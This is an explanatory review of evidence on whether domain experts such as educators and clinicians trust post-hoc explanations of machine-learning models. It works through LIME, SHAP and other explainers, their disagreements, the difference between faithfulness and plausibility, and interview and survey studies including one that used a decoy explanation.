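# Do domain experts trust post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models? The evidence from interviews and user studies

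## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what does it mean to trust one?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction that a separate method produces after the model has been trained. This method, called an explainer, does not change the model. It typically feeds the model many inputs, records the outputs, and summarizes the results in a readable form, usually a short list of the features that most influenced the prediction. Explainers exist because accurate models are often too complex to understand directly. A neural network combines so many numbers that nobody can trace how it reached a prediction, even by reading its code.

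Many of the people who would act on such predictions are domain experts, such as doctors, teachers and fraud analysts, who know their field but usually have no training in machine learning. An explanation is meant to let them check the model against what they know. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. The explainer lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor then decides whether those reasons are sensible.

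Predicting whether a student will pass an online course is a simple example. The course logs every click, and a programmer can use the logs to compute quantities such as how many quiz problems each student attempted, how long the student spent on videos, and whether the student watched them in the right week. A model takes these quantities as its inputs, or features, and calculates the probability that the student will pass. For *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) built models of this kind for nine university courses, with 110 features each, so that they could ask educators about the explanations. Suppose the model gives one student a 0.90 probability of passing. A feature attribution gives each input a score, which is positive if the input pushed the probability up and negative if it pushed the probability down. The scores depend on what "pushed" means, and the two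 most popular explainers define it differently.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and "local" means that it describes the model's behaviour around one case. For the student above it works like this:

1. Perturb the case. LIME generates several thousand artificial students by altering the real student's feature values.
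2. Query the model. Each artificial student goes through the model, which returns a probability of passing.
3. Weight by closeness. Artificial students who resemble the real one count for more in what follows.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results.
5. Read off its weights. These are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

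where $f$ is the original model, $x$ the real student, $z$ an artificial one, $z'$ a simplified description of $z$, and $\pi_x(z)$ the closeness weight, which shrinks exponentially with distance. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. In practice it often amounts to a cap on the number of features shown, and Swamy and colleagues kept the default cap of ten.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the version of LIME that people run on tables of numbers. By default, LIME cuts each feature into four bins with equal shares of the data, so the teacher reads that "between 12 and 20 problems attempted" mattered, rather than that the number of problems mattered. LIME also draws each feature independently when it generates artificial students. If real students who watch few videos also pause them rarely, the artificial students won't show that pattern, and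 the model will score combinations that no real student would produce.

The explanation is also less local than the term suggests. Under the default settings that Garreau and von Luxburg give, an artificial student who shares no bin with the real one still gets roughly half the weight of one who shares every bin. This follows from their weighting formula and holds for any number of features. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same student can also rank the features differently, though using more samples reduces this variation.

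Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no linear fit will describe it well. LIME can measure the fit's error on the samples it generates, and a careful user would want to see that number next to the bars.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the gap between this student's prediction and the average prediction among the model's input features. It does this using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing.

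Let $v(S)$ be the prediction one would expect when knowing only the features in the set $S$. With $n$ features in the full set $N$, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to the features already known. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could be added.

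In an example with two features, let A be the number of quiz problems attempted and B the habit of watching videos on schedule. The expected prediction is 0.50 when neither is known, 0.70 when only A is known, and 0.60 when only B is known. When both are known, it is the model's actual prediction for the student, 0.90.

| Order of arrival | Change credited to A | Change credited to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
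| A, then B | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The scores sum to 0.40, the difference between 0.50 and 0.90. Alone, A would add 0.20 and B would add 0.10. The remaining 0.10 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits it evenly between them.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one score per feature, only this rule has three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it as much or more. This is a mathematical advantage over LIME, whose designers chose its weighting by judgement. But the proof only covers how the scores are assigned, and does not show that a teacher who reads 0.25 and 0.15 will draw the right conclusion from them.

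Computing the scores exactly is infeasible for large models, since 110 features have more than $10^{33}$ subsets. A common approximation, KernelSHAP, adapts LIME's method. It switches groups of features on and off, queries the model and fits a weighted linear regression, with the weights chosen so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values. The model still needs a value for every feature, including those treated as unknown. The usual solution is to draw the missing values from the data as though the features were independent, which again produces improbable students.

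### Why two faithful explainers can disagree

The model $f = 0.3a + 0.1b$ is simple enough to understand without an explainer. If both features average zero across students, the average prediction is 0. A student with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ gets a prediction of 0.2.

LIME in its plain linear form, without bins, recovers the model's weights, 0.3 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, and so ranks $a$ first. Lundberg and Lee showed that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. SHAP therefore ranks $b$ first, with a score of $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, and gives $a$ a score of $0.3 \times 0 = 0$.

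Neither explanation is wrong. The two bar charts would look alike, but they show different things. The LIME weights show how steeply the prediction would move if a feature changed, and the SHAP scores show how much this student's values moved the prediction away from the average. A teacher who wants to know which change would shift the score most per unit needs the LIME weights, while a teacher who wants to know why this student's score is unusual needs the SHAP scores.

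Data scientists seem to know that different explainers produce different kinds of numbers. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 24 said that importance values from different explainers are not directly comparable. They counted explanations as disagreeing if the top features were different, were in a different order, or had different signs. The explanations in the toy example also disagree by that standard, because the top feature changes.

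Even two explanations labelled "LIME" can report different quantities. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular explainers all fit a simple model to the complex one over some neighbourhood of the case, but differ in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the error. For a linear model, a variant of LIME that adds continuous noise to the inputs returns the weights. A version that switches inputs on and off returns each weight multiplied by the input's value, which in the example above gives 0 and 0.2, the same as SHAP. For the default version, which uses bins, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* found that the scores are proportional to the linear model's weights, but the constant of proportionality depends on the bin the student falls into. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) had already noted that binning removes the obvious link between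 LIME's output and the model's slope.

Explanations of nonlinear models also disagree for a deeper reason, which is that a straight-line explanation of a curved model has to be wrong somewhere. Han and colleagues proved, in what they call a no free lunch theorem, that however well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest simple model. It therefore makes little sense to look for the best explainer until someone specifies which changes to the inputs they care about.

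Some explanations don't use scores. A counterfactual explanation shows which changes to the inputs would change the prediction. For example, if this student had attempted four problems instead of fifteen, the model would have predicted a fail. A rule-based explanation states conditions that are sufficient for the prediction. The Anchors method, for example, might produce the rule that if a student attempts more than ten problems and watches the videos on time, the model predicts a pass. Both kinds are easier to put into a sentence than a Shapley value. But they still describe the model, and don't show what would happen to a student who changed their habits.

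### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how well it fits what the reader already believes, and hence how convincing it is. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers were confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge believes the model followed reasoning that it didn't, and has no reason to look further. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct, and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

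Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanation quality, including those by experts, therefore measure plausibility. This seems right when readers have only the chart, but it is less clear when they can also change an input and check whether the model's output moves as the chart implies, which is a small test of faithfulness.

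Researchers have built several such tests. The most direct uses a model whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that could use at most ten features for any case and checked how many of those features LIME recovered; it found over 90 percent on average. Another test erases the features with the highest scores and sees whether the prediction changes. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, defined a single number, the F-score, as the share of points around a case at which the explanation's simple model gives the same or nearly the same output as the real one. (They call plausibility "alignment".)

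None of these tests is neutral. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju tested explainers on a neural network that predicts life expectancy. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best when the test replaced features with zero. When the test added continuous noise, the best were Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad, which report the model's slope at or around the case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg advised against treating faithfulness as yes or no. Any explanation simpler than its model loses something, so the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose.

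A faithful explanation can also be uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation of a single case tells the reader nothing tangible about the model unless the reader is also assured that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar cases. Without that assurance, knowing that quiz attempts raised this student's score does not justify a guess about another student. This limitation matters because experts usually see explanations one case at a time.

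### What "trust" can refer to

Saying that a teacher trusts an explanation may mean only that she believes the chart correctly shows what drove the model's output. This is trust in the explanation, and it is justified if the explanation is faithful. Trust in the model is the belief that its predictions are good. Ribeiro and colleagues divided trust in the model into trusting one prediction enough to act on it and trusting the model to behave reasonably once deployed.

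Trust in an explanation and trust in the model can move in opposite directions, and sometimes they should. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The students believed the explanation and therefore stopped trusting the model. If success were measured by whether explanations increased trust in the model, this experiment would count as a failure. Because the students answered the same questions twice and there was no comparison group, some of the change may come from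 being asked again.

Preference is weaker than either. A teacher who picks LIME's chart over SHAP's may believe both or neither, and may be choosing the less bad of the two. Swamy and colleagues asked educators which explanation they agreed with most, which is a question about preference and plausibility more than about belief in what the model computed. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues showed participants an explanation and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, whether they would recommend or reject the model. They describe the result in some places as trust in the model and in others as trust in the explanation, but the scale measures trust in the model. A doctor who rejects a model because the explanation highlights the wrong part of an X-ray may trust the explanation completely.

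All of these are forms of stated trust, which people report in an interview or on a scale. Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the model's output, whether the output is right or wrong. To measure it, a study must record people's decisions, preferably including some made when the model is wrong, because someone who follows good and bad advice alike has not used the explanation to tell them apart.

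Better decisions do not prove that an explanation was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical explainer for a text classifier that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept predictions with highlighted words and doubt those with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve, even though every explanation misrepresented what the model had done. The example is artificial, but a milder version needs only some correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right.

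### What "confounded" can refer to

In statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them vary together though neither affects the other. Researchers who study explanations use the same word for situations that require experts to react in quite different ways.

Swamy and colleagues mixed a corrupted explanation in with the real ones as a control and called it a "confounder". They started from a counterfactual method and deliberately switched features from indicators of passing to indicators of failing. "Decoy explanation" is a clearer name, since a confounder usually means a common cause and none is involved here. The right response to a decoy is to disbelieve the explanation, though the model behind it may be good.

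When a faithful explanation shows that a model relies on a spurious cue, the fault is in the model. The snow behind the wolves is one example. Ribeiro and colleagues gave another, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. Here the expert should believe the explanation and reject the model. An expert who dismisses the explanation because the words look silly will miss the model's flaw.

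The remaining case is harder because the explanation can be faithful and the model can predict well. Suppose quiz attempts get the highest score for our student, and students with free evenings both attempt more problems and pass more often. Attempts then predict passing, in this course and in similar future courses, even if attempting more problems doesn't improve anyone's grade. The explanation is true of the model, but the teacher makes a mistake by reading it as a statement about causes and making the quizzes compulsory.

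Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Shapley Values* that readers interpret explanations causally because people have a strong tendency to reason in causal terms and everyday explanations usually cite causes. Ordinary SHAP values ignore causal relations among the features, so two situations with the same data and model but different causal relations produce identical scores. Heskes and colleagues proposed a version that accounts for these relations, but someone has to supply at least part of the causal structure from outside the model.

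Garreau and von Luxburg retell a well-known example from medicine, in which a model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The likely reason is that asthmatic patients received the quickest treatment. This hidden factor is not a common cause, since the asthma prompted the treatment, but the misreading is the same. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is true of the model, but a hospital that took it to mean that asthma protects patients would give them lower priority for treatment.

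## Do experts settle on one explainer when explainers disagree?

When LIME and SHAP give a teacher different charts for the same model, she has no way to check either chart against the model. She can pick the one that looks right or ignore both. Swamy and colleagues (2023) interviewed educators to find out which chart they would pick and whether they would all pick the same one. They concluded that educators don't consistently prefer any explainer and often choose a fake. The counts support most of this, but they show more agreement among the educators than the paper's wording suggests.

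### The courses and the explanations

All nine courses came from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. Seven were massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone could join. The other two were flipped classrooms, where enrolled students watch lectures and do quizzes online before coming to class.

The researchers arranged the courses in five pairs, so that the two courses in a pair differed mainly in one respect. Two pairs each had a flipped classroom and a MOOC on the same subject, linear algebra in one pair and functional programming in the other. The third had a course with many quizzes per video and a course with fewer. The fourth had two runs of the same numerical analysis course, with pass rates of 8 and 71 percent, and the fifth had the English and French versions of a course on African cities. The researchers reasoned that if the explanations reflect how students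 learn, they should differ between the two courses in a pair in a way that makes sense to a teacher.

Each course had its own neural network, a bidirectional LSTM that processed a student's weeks in the course both forwards and backwards, with 110 features per week. The researchers then ran LIME and KernelSHAP on 100 students per course, half of whom had passed. They chose these students to cover the whole range of predicted probabilities, deliberately including some whose results the network had predicted confidently but wrongly.

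They then averaged the scores over the 100 students, so the educators never saw an explanation for an individual student, which is what LIME and SHAP each produce. If a feature raises one student's prediction and lowers another's, it can look unimportant in the average. Swamy and colleagues suggest that explanations may work better for individual students than for whole courses.

The third explanation was the decoy, with its switched signs of passing and failing. The researchers built it from the contrastive explanation method, which looks for features that must be present or absent for the prediction to stay the same. The paper doesn't say how many features they switched. Only the direction was false, so an educator who looked mainly at which features had long bars, and less at whether the bars were green or red, had no particular reason to reject the decoy.

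### How much LIME and SHAP disagreed

Swamy and colleagues measured disagreement in two ways. Jaccard similarity compares the two top-ten lists $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the lists share five features, they contain fifteen distinct features in total, so the similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the features. It is 1 when two explainers rank them identically and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

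LIME and SHAP did not agree strongly on any course by either measure. Each explainer's top-ten lists for different courses were more alike than the two explainers' lists for the same course. On the full rankings, the only strong agreement was among SHAP's results for the four courses in the flipped-versus-MOOC pairs. LIME's rankings for different courses did not correlate with each other.

 

The Spearman result deserves less weight than the Jaccard one. LIME's cap of ten features leaves many of the 110 at or near zero, and the order among those is close to arbitrary. This setting therefore explains some of the low correlation, which would probably rise if LIME could report more features.

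The disagreements about direction are harder to dismiss. For both numerical analysis and geomatics (the study of geographic data), SHAP scored the number of distinct problems a student attempted as an important sign of failing, while LIME scored it as neutral or as a sign of passing. For starting quizzes early, LIME's score was positive and SHAP's was negative. Both explainers rated these features as important, but the decoy's only flaw was a reversed direction, which doesn't stand out when the real explainers also differ on direction.

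*Evaluating the Explainers*, a 2022 study from the same laboratory, had already found this pattern with five explainers and five MOOCs. When the researchers plotted the explanations by similarity, the points clustered by explainer and not by course, so an explanation depended more on which explainer produced it than on which course it described.

That study also tried to find out which explainer was right. The instructor of a signal-processing course had mapped which weeks built on which, so a model predicting performance in week 5 should plausibly rely on behaviour in week 4. LIME, a version of SHAP and the contrastive method all partly recovered this link. For week 9, which builds on weeks 5 and 6, LIME missed the link and the other two found only traces of it. In the doctoral thesis that collects this work, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025),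 Vinitra Swamy concedes that the network may not use the prerequisites at all. If so, an explainer that failed to find them was correct.

### The interviews

The researchers interviewed 26 educators for 30 to 45 minutes each. They used the first five interviews as pilots to improve the charts and questions, and the results come from the other 21. All 21 taught technical subjects at universities, 12 had taught a MOOC, and six had worked with MOOC data. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks. These educators read charts as part of their work, so teachers in general would probably find the task harder.

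Ten educators considered the two functional programming courses, and eleven considered numerical analysis and geomatics. The interviewer asked each educator to imagine teaching one of the courses while a colleague taught the other. The educators were told that neural networks predicted passing and failing with at least 90 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for students who pass and students who fail). They were also told that three state-of-the-art methods, labelled M1, M2 and M3, had been used to explain the networks, but not that one of the three was corrupted.

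Before seeing any charts, each educator picked the two features they thought best indicated passing and the two they thought best indicated failing. This was to record their beliefs before an explanation could influence them. They chose from a list of eleven features in the programming scenario and eight in the other. The lists contained the top positive and top negative feature from each method, including the decoy.

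The interviewer then showed the educator the three charts and asked which explanation the educator agreed with most and why. The interviewer also asked how much the three explanations agreed with each other, on a scale from 1 to 5. The interviewer repeated these questions for the second course but reshuffled the labels, so LIME might be M1 for the first course and M3 for the second.

The educators noticed that the charts conflicted. They gave an average agreement score of 2.8 for each programming course, 2.54 for geomatics and 2.09 for numerical analysis. These scores cover all three charts, so they don't show how much of the conflict the educators attributed to the decoy.

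### What the educators chose

The paper reports percentages, from which the counts follow. (It prints 19.2 percent for the decoy in geomatics, which should be 18.2, or two educators out of eleven.)

| Course | SHAP | LIME | Decoy | Educators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional programming, flipped | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Functional programming, MOOC | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
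| Geomatics | 0 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 12 | 42 |

The educators chose the decoy 12 times out of 42, compared with an expected 14 if they had picked at random. Random picking would produce 12 or fewer about three times in ten, so this result is not good evidence that the educators could tell the decoy from the real explanations. With only 42 choices, though, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to do so.

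The table's counts also show that either 10 or 11 of the 21 educators chose the decoy at least once. In the second scenario, only one of the eleven educators chose the same method for both courses. That educator must have chosen the decoy twice, because nobody chose LIME for numerical analysis or SHAP for geomatics.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because the question asked for the explanation they agreed with most, and the paper mentions no option to reject all three. Someone who found every chart unconvincing still had to pick one. There is also no ground truth for LIME and SHAP in these courses. The decoy was corrupted, but nobody established that LIME or SHAP described the network accurately, so choosing SHAP over the decoy wasn't necessarily the better answer. Swamy and colleagues call the educators' views the closest available approximation to ground truth, but the educators'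 choices measure, at most, how plausible they found the explanations.

The choices within individual courses suggest that educators did have preferences, even though the totals of 17, 13 and 12 are close. Eight of ten educators chose SHAP for the flipped programming course. If all ten had picked at random, eight or more would have chosen the same method only about once in a hundred times. Nine of eleven chose LIME for geomatics, and at least that much agreement on any one method would occur by chance about once in 240 times. Only the choices for the programming MOOC, which split 4, 3 and 3, look random.

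The paper's statement that experts disagree about which explanation to trust is only partly right. In two of the four courses they agreed quite strongly, but they did not favour the same explainer from one course to the next.

The paper makes a lot of this inconsistency, pointing out that only three of 21 educators chose the same method for both of their courses. But this mostly repeats what the table already shows. Suppose each educator's second choice had nothing to do with the first, and keep the totals for each course as they are. The expected number of repeats in the programming scenario is

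$$\frac{8\times3+1\times3+1\times4}{10}=3.1$$

and in the other scenario it is $5\times2/11$, or about 0.9. That makes about four repeats, against the three observed. The shuffled labels also meant that educators couldn't stay loyal to a method on purpose. They could repeat a choice only by judging the new chart on its merits or by recognising a method's style.

### Did they choose what they already believed?

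Swamy and colleagues think the educators chose explanations that confirmed their beliefs. They call this "a possible reason" for the changing preferences in the body of the results, but present it as the explanation in the summary a few paragraphs later. The features that educators picked beforehand allow a partial test of this claim.

The first result seems to count against the idea that educators chose explanations that agreed with them. Of the features they had marked as signs of passing or failing, only 26.49 percent had the same direction in the explanation they later chose. The figure was 38.6 percent for numerical analysis, 25 percent for geomatics, 21 percent for the flipped programming course and 20 percent for the MOOC, according to Swamy's thesis.

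However, it isn't clear what match rate to expect by chance. If every feature had a positive or negative score, random guesses would get the direction right half the time, but LIME gives many features no score, and those can't match. The match rate could also be low even if experts chose the chart that best fit their own views, since all three charts may have fit those views poorly.

On a looser test that ignores direction, 46.8 percent of the features that educators picked were among the top three in their chosen explanation. In numerical analysis, the figure was 68.2 percent. If "top three" refers to the features on the educators' list, random picks would succeed 3 times in 8 in one scenario and 3 times in 11 in the other, or about 33 percent overall. So the educators had a moderate tendency to choose explanations that emphasised the same features they had.

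Swamy and colleagues don't report how well the educators' features matched the two explanations they rejected. That comparison would settle whether educators prefer explanations that match the features they had already picked. A 10 percent match with the rejected charts would support this idea, while a 26 percent match would leave it without support. The data should exist, since every educator picked features first and then saw all three charts.

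The thesis also concludes that the partial overlap validates the explainers. This doesn't follow, because an educator who picks whichever of three charts is closest to their own views will partly agree with it even if all three are made up.

Results from geomatics offer some circumstantial evidence that experts prefer the explainer that confirms their beliefs. Seven times, educators in that subject marked the number of distinct problems attempted as a sign that a student would pass. LIME gave that feature a neutral or positive score, SHAP gave it a negative one, and LIME won the vote nine to zero. But in numerical analysis, SHAP also gave the feature a negative score and won the vote six to zero.

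A simpler explanation, that people prefer either LIME's few large bars or SHAP's many small ones, is also incomplete, because the same eleven people unanimously passed over LIME for one course and mostly chose it for the other. The content of the particular chart must have persuaded them. Prior belief is the most likely reason, but then the educators' beliefs must have been fairly similar, and the paper says that they were diverse.

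The scenario given to the educators also conflicts with the paper's table of courses. According to the table, numerical analysis had 9.14 quizzes per video and geomatics had 3.89. Yet the scenario described numerical analysis as having many videos and few quizzes, and geomatics as having many more quizzes than videos. The results section calls geomatics the "high active learning" course in one place and the low one in another. A different chapter of the thesis lists 32 quizzes and 35 videos for geomatics, which fits neither description well. If the interviewers used the scenario as printed, eleven educators formed their expectations about a course that differed from the one the network had learned from. The counts of who chose what are still valid, but the match rates for these two courses are hard to interpret.

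### Ideas for better courses

Despite all this, 18 of the 21 educators (85.71 percent) came up with at least one idea for improving a course. (The closing chapter of the thesis says "over 75%", though an earlier chapter repeats the higher figure.)

In this part of the interview, the researchers showed educators which features changed most in importance between the two courses in a pair, and when in the course each one mattered, instead of competing charts. In the programming scenario, the signs of success were checking quiz problems three times in a row near the end of the course and the time spent per correct answer throughout. Attendance near the end was among the signs of failure. Educators rated their agreement with such insights at 4 out of 5 in this scenario and 3.81 in the other.

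Swamy and colleagues infer that the combined insights are more trustworthy than any single explainer. But the educators didn't rate the individual explainers on that scale. They only picked a favourite from three, so there is no single-explainer score to compare with the combined insights' 4.

The educators' ideas were sensible and rather general. In the programming scenario, 70 percent of educators suggested changing the curriculum, for instance by reordering the material, and 55 percent of answers involved spreading problems more evenly through the course. In the other scenario, over a third of participants suggested shorter videos. An experienced teacher might well suggest any of these without seeing an explanation. The study had no group that did the exercise without one, and nobody tried the ideas on a course. The two coders agreed closely on which ideas each educator had proposed (Cohen's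 kappa was about 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that only shows that they classified the answers reliably.

The insights for the second scenario listed time per correct answer near the end of the course as a sign of failure. Several educators reasoned that students were slowing down because the later quizzes went straight into difficult questions, and proposed easier warm-up problems. They may be right, but they were assuming the questions were difficult, since the chart contained nothing about difficulty. The researchers also noticed that educators had trouble with the fact that the scores didn't support simple causal claims.

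So an explanation can be useful for prompting ideas even when its reader doesn't know whether it is faithful. But a decoy explanation might have worked equally well, and the study didn't test this.

### What later studies add

Nobody appears to have repeated the educators' study with a new group and a decoy. The closest follow-up, from the same laboratory, is in Swamy's thesis. She and her collaborators asked 20 learning scientists, five of them in pilot interviews, what they would do when two sources of advice disagreed about a student. The sources were human teaching assistants in one version and, in the other, two models with the same architecture, information and accuracy (96.65 percent).

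The interviews covered three imaginary students. For the first, the two sources agreed that the student was struggling but gave slightly different reasons. For the second, the reasons were completely different, and for the third, the predictions differed too. Trust in the teaching assistants stayed level across the three cases, while trust in the models fell as the disagreement grew. The study's description suggests that all the interviewees considered the assistants first, so some of the difference may come from seeing the same disagreements a second time.

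The second student is the most relevant case because one source gave reasons that a teacher could act on and the other didn't. Eleven of the 15 participants counted the assistant with the actionable reasons among those they trusted. Some participants also planned to help a student based on a model's reasons without saying they trusted the model. When these experts couldn't resolve a disagreement, they seem to have judged the advice by whether they could use it.

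Three of the 15 participants couldn't imagine two models with the same architecture agreeing on a prediction for different reasons, but this happens easily. The researchers trained the same network five times on data from a signal-processing course, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy hardly changed, but the contrastive method gave time spent on videos in week 10 a score of 0.00 for one network and 0.34 for another. Even a teacher who settled on one explainer could therefore get different explanations after routine retraining.

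Studies that compare LIME and SHAP directly haven't produced a clear winner either. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten software researchers judged both explainers on predictions about architecture technical debt (design shortcuts that make software harder to change later). They rated LIME higher for accessibility and SHAP higher for informativeness. LIME also scored higher for interactivity, 3.50 to 3.30, but across ten raters that gap is only two points in total, so one person could account for it.

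*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) examined whether people could use the explanations, a more demanding question than which they liked. About three-quarters of its 46 participants said the explanations didn't give them enough information to deal with a new case, and the proportion was similar for LIME and SHAP. People using SHAP tended to be more confident when their answers were correct, but those using LIME did not, an advantage for SHAP that a preference survey would not show.

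The differences between explainers may also matter less once their output is translated into prose. In *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), a language model turns an explainer's results into feedback for students. The choice among three explainers made no overall difference to which style of explanation the students preferred, although they found feedback based on one of them, a variant called MC-LIME, more actionable. The participants were university students, so the result may not carry over to teachers.

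Swamy responded by moving away from post-hoc explainers. A 2023 viewpoint article states this position in its title, *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, and much of the thesis develops models whose structure supplies the explanation. Such models would remove the conflict between LIME and SHAP, since there would be no separate explainer to choose, but experts might still disagree about what to trust. The laboratory showed explanations from one such model, InterpretCC, to 56 teachers. They preferred it on most criteria, but they compared it with other interpretable models, not with LIME or SHAP.

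## Which kinds of explanation do practitioners prefer, and why?

The educators had no consistent preference between LIME and SHAP, but both were shown as bar charts. Clinicians' preferences are more consistent when they compare a feature attribution with a counterfactual or a rule for the same prediction. In recent studies, most preferred the attribution, and the reasons they gave were mostly how easily they could read it and whether it matched their experience.

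### Three explanations of one patient's risk

In the most detailed comparison, a July 2026 preprint titled *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic health systems. Another 23 people started the survey but didn't finish it, so clinicians with little patience for explanations may be missing. The survey concerned a neural network that predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The network uses 55 features, such as heart rate and laboratory results, recorded repeatedly over time.

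The researchers made five synthetic patients by adding noise to real high-risk records, and explained the network's prediction for each patient in three ways.

The attribution came from Integrated Gradients. This method starts from a reference patient, moves gradually towards the real one, and adds up how much each feature changes the prediction along the way. If $x$ is the real patient, $r$ the reference patient and $f$ the model, feature $i$ gets the score

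$$(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

This gives the same scores as SHAP when the model is linear, the features are independent, and the reference is the average case. Brown and colleagues used the median of 100 training cases as the reference.

The counterfactual came from CoMTE, which replaces as few of the patient's features as possible with other patients' measurements until the risk drops below the 95th percentile. For one patient, this took a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplied oxygen and higher blood pressure. The rule came from Anchors and listed conditions, such as a heart rate above 92 and a breathing rate above 20, that would probably keep the risk above the same threshold whatever the other values were. Both explanations therefore concern only whether the patient's risk is above or below the 95th percentile, and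 a patient who drops to the 94th is still in danger.

Before seeing any explanation, each clinician looked at a table of 13 features and ranked the five that best indicated the patient was at risk. The clinician then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order, and could revise the ranking after each. The researchers counted how many features changed rank each time. Clinicians also rated three statements about each explanation from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree): that it increased their trust in the model's predictions, that it increased their understanding of the model, and that they understood the explanation itself.

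| Average per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features that changed rank | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution came first on all four measures, and each lead was statistically significant. But its leads in the ratings were only about 0.2 of a point, on a scale where one point separates "neutral" from "agree somewhat". In a final questionnaire about each kind of explanation in general, attribution again had the highest averages, though its leads in trust and in both kinds of understanding were no longer significant. The lead in trust hadn't shrunk, but each clinician now gave one rating per kind of explanation instead of five, which makes a difference of the same size harder to detect.

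The re-ranking is the most interesting measure because it doesn't depend on clinicians' self-reports. Clinicians moved an average of 0.68 features per explanation (SD 1.30). If they could move at most five, these figures imply that they left their ranking unchanged at least six times in ten. The count ignores direction, so demoting a feature because the chart looked wrong counted the same as promoting it because the chart was convincing.

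The design also gave attribution an advantage. Its chart showed the five features with the largest scores, plus any other feature that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. The chart averaged 5.6 features, compared with 3.8 for the counterfactual, so clinicians had more features to draw on when revising a list of five.

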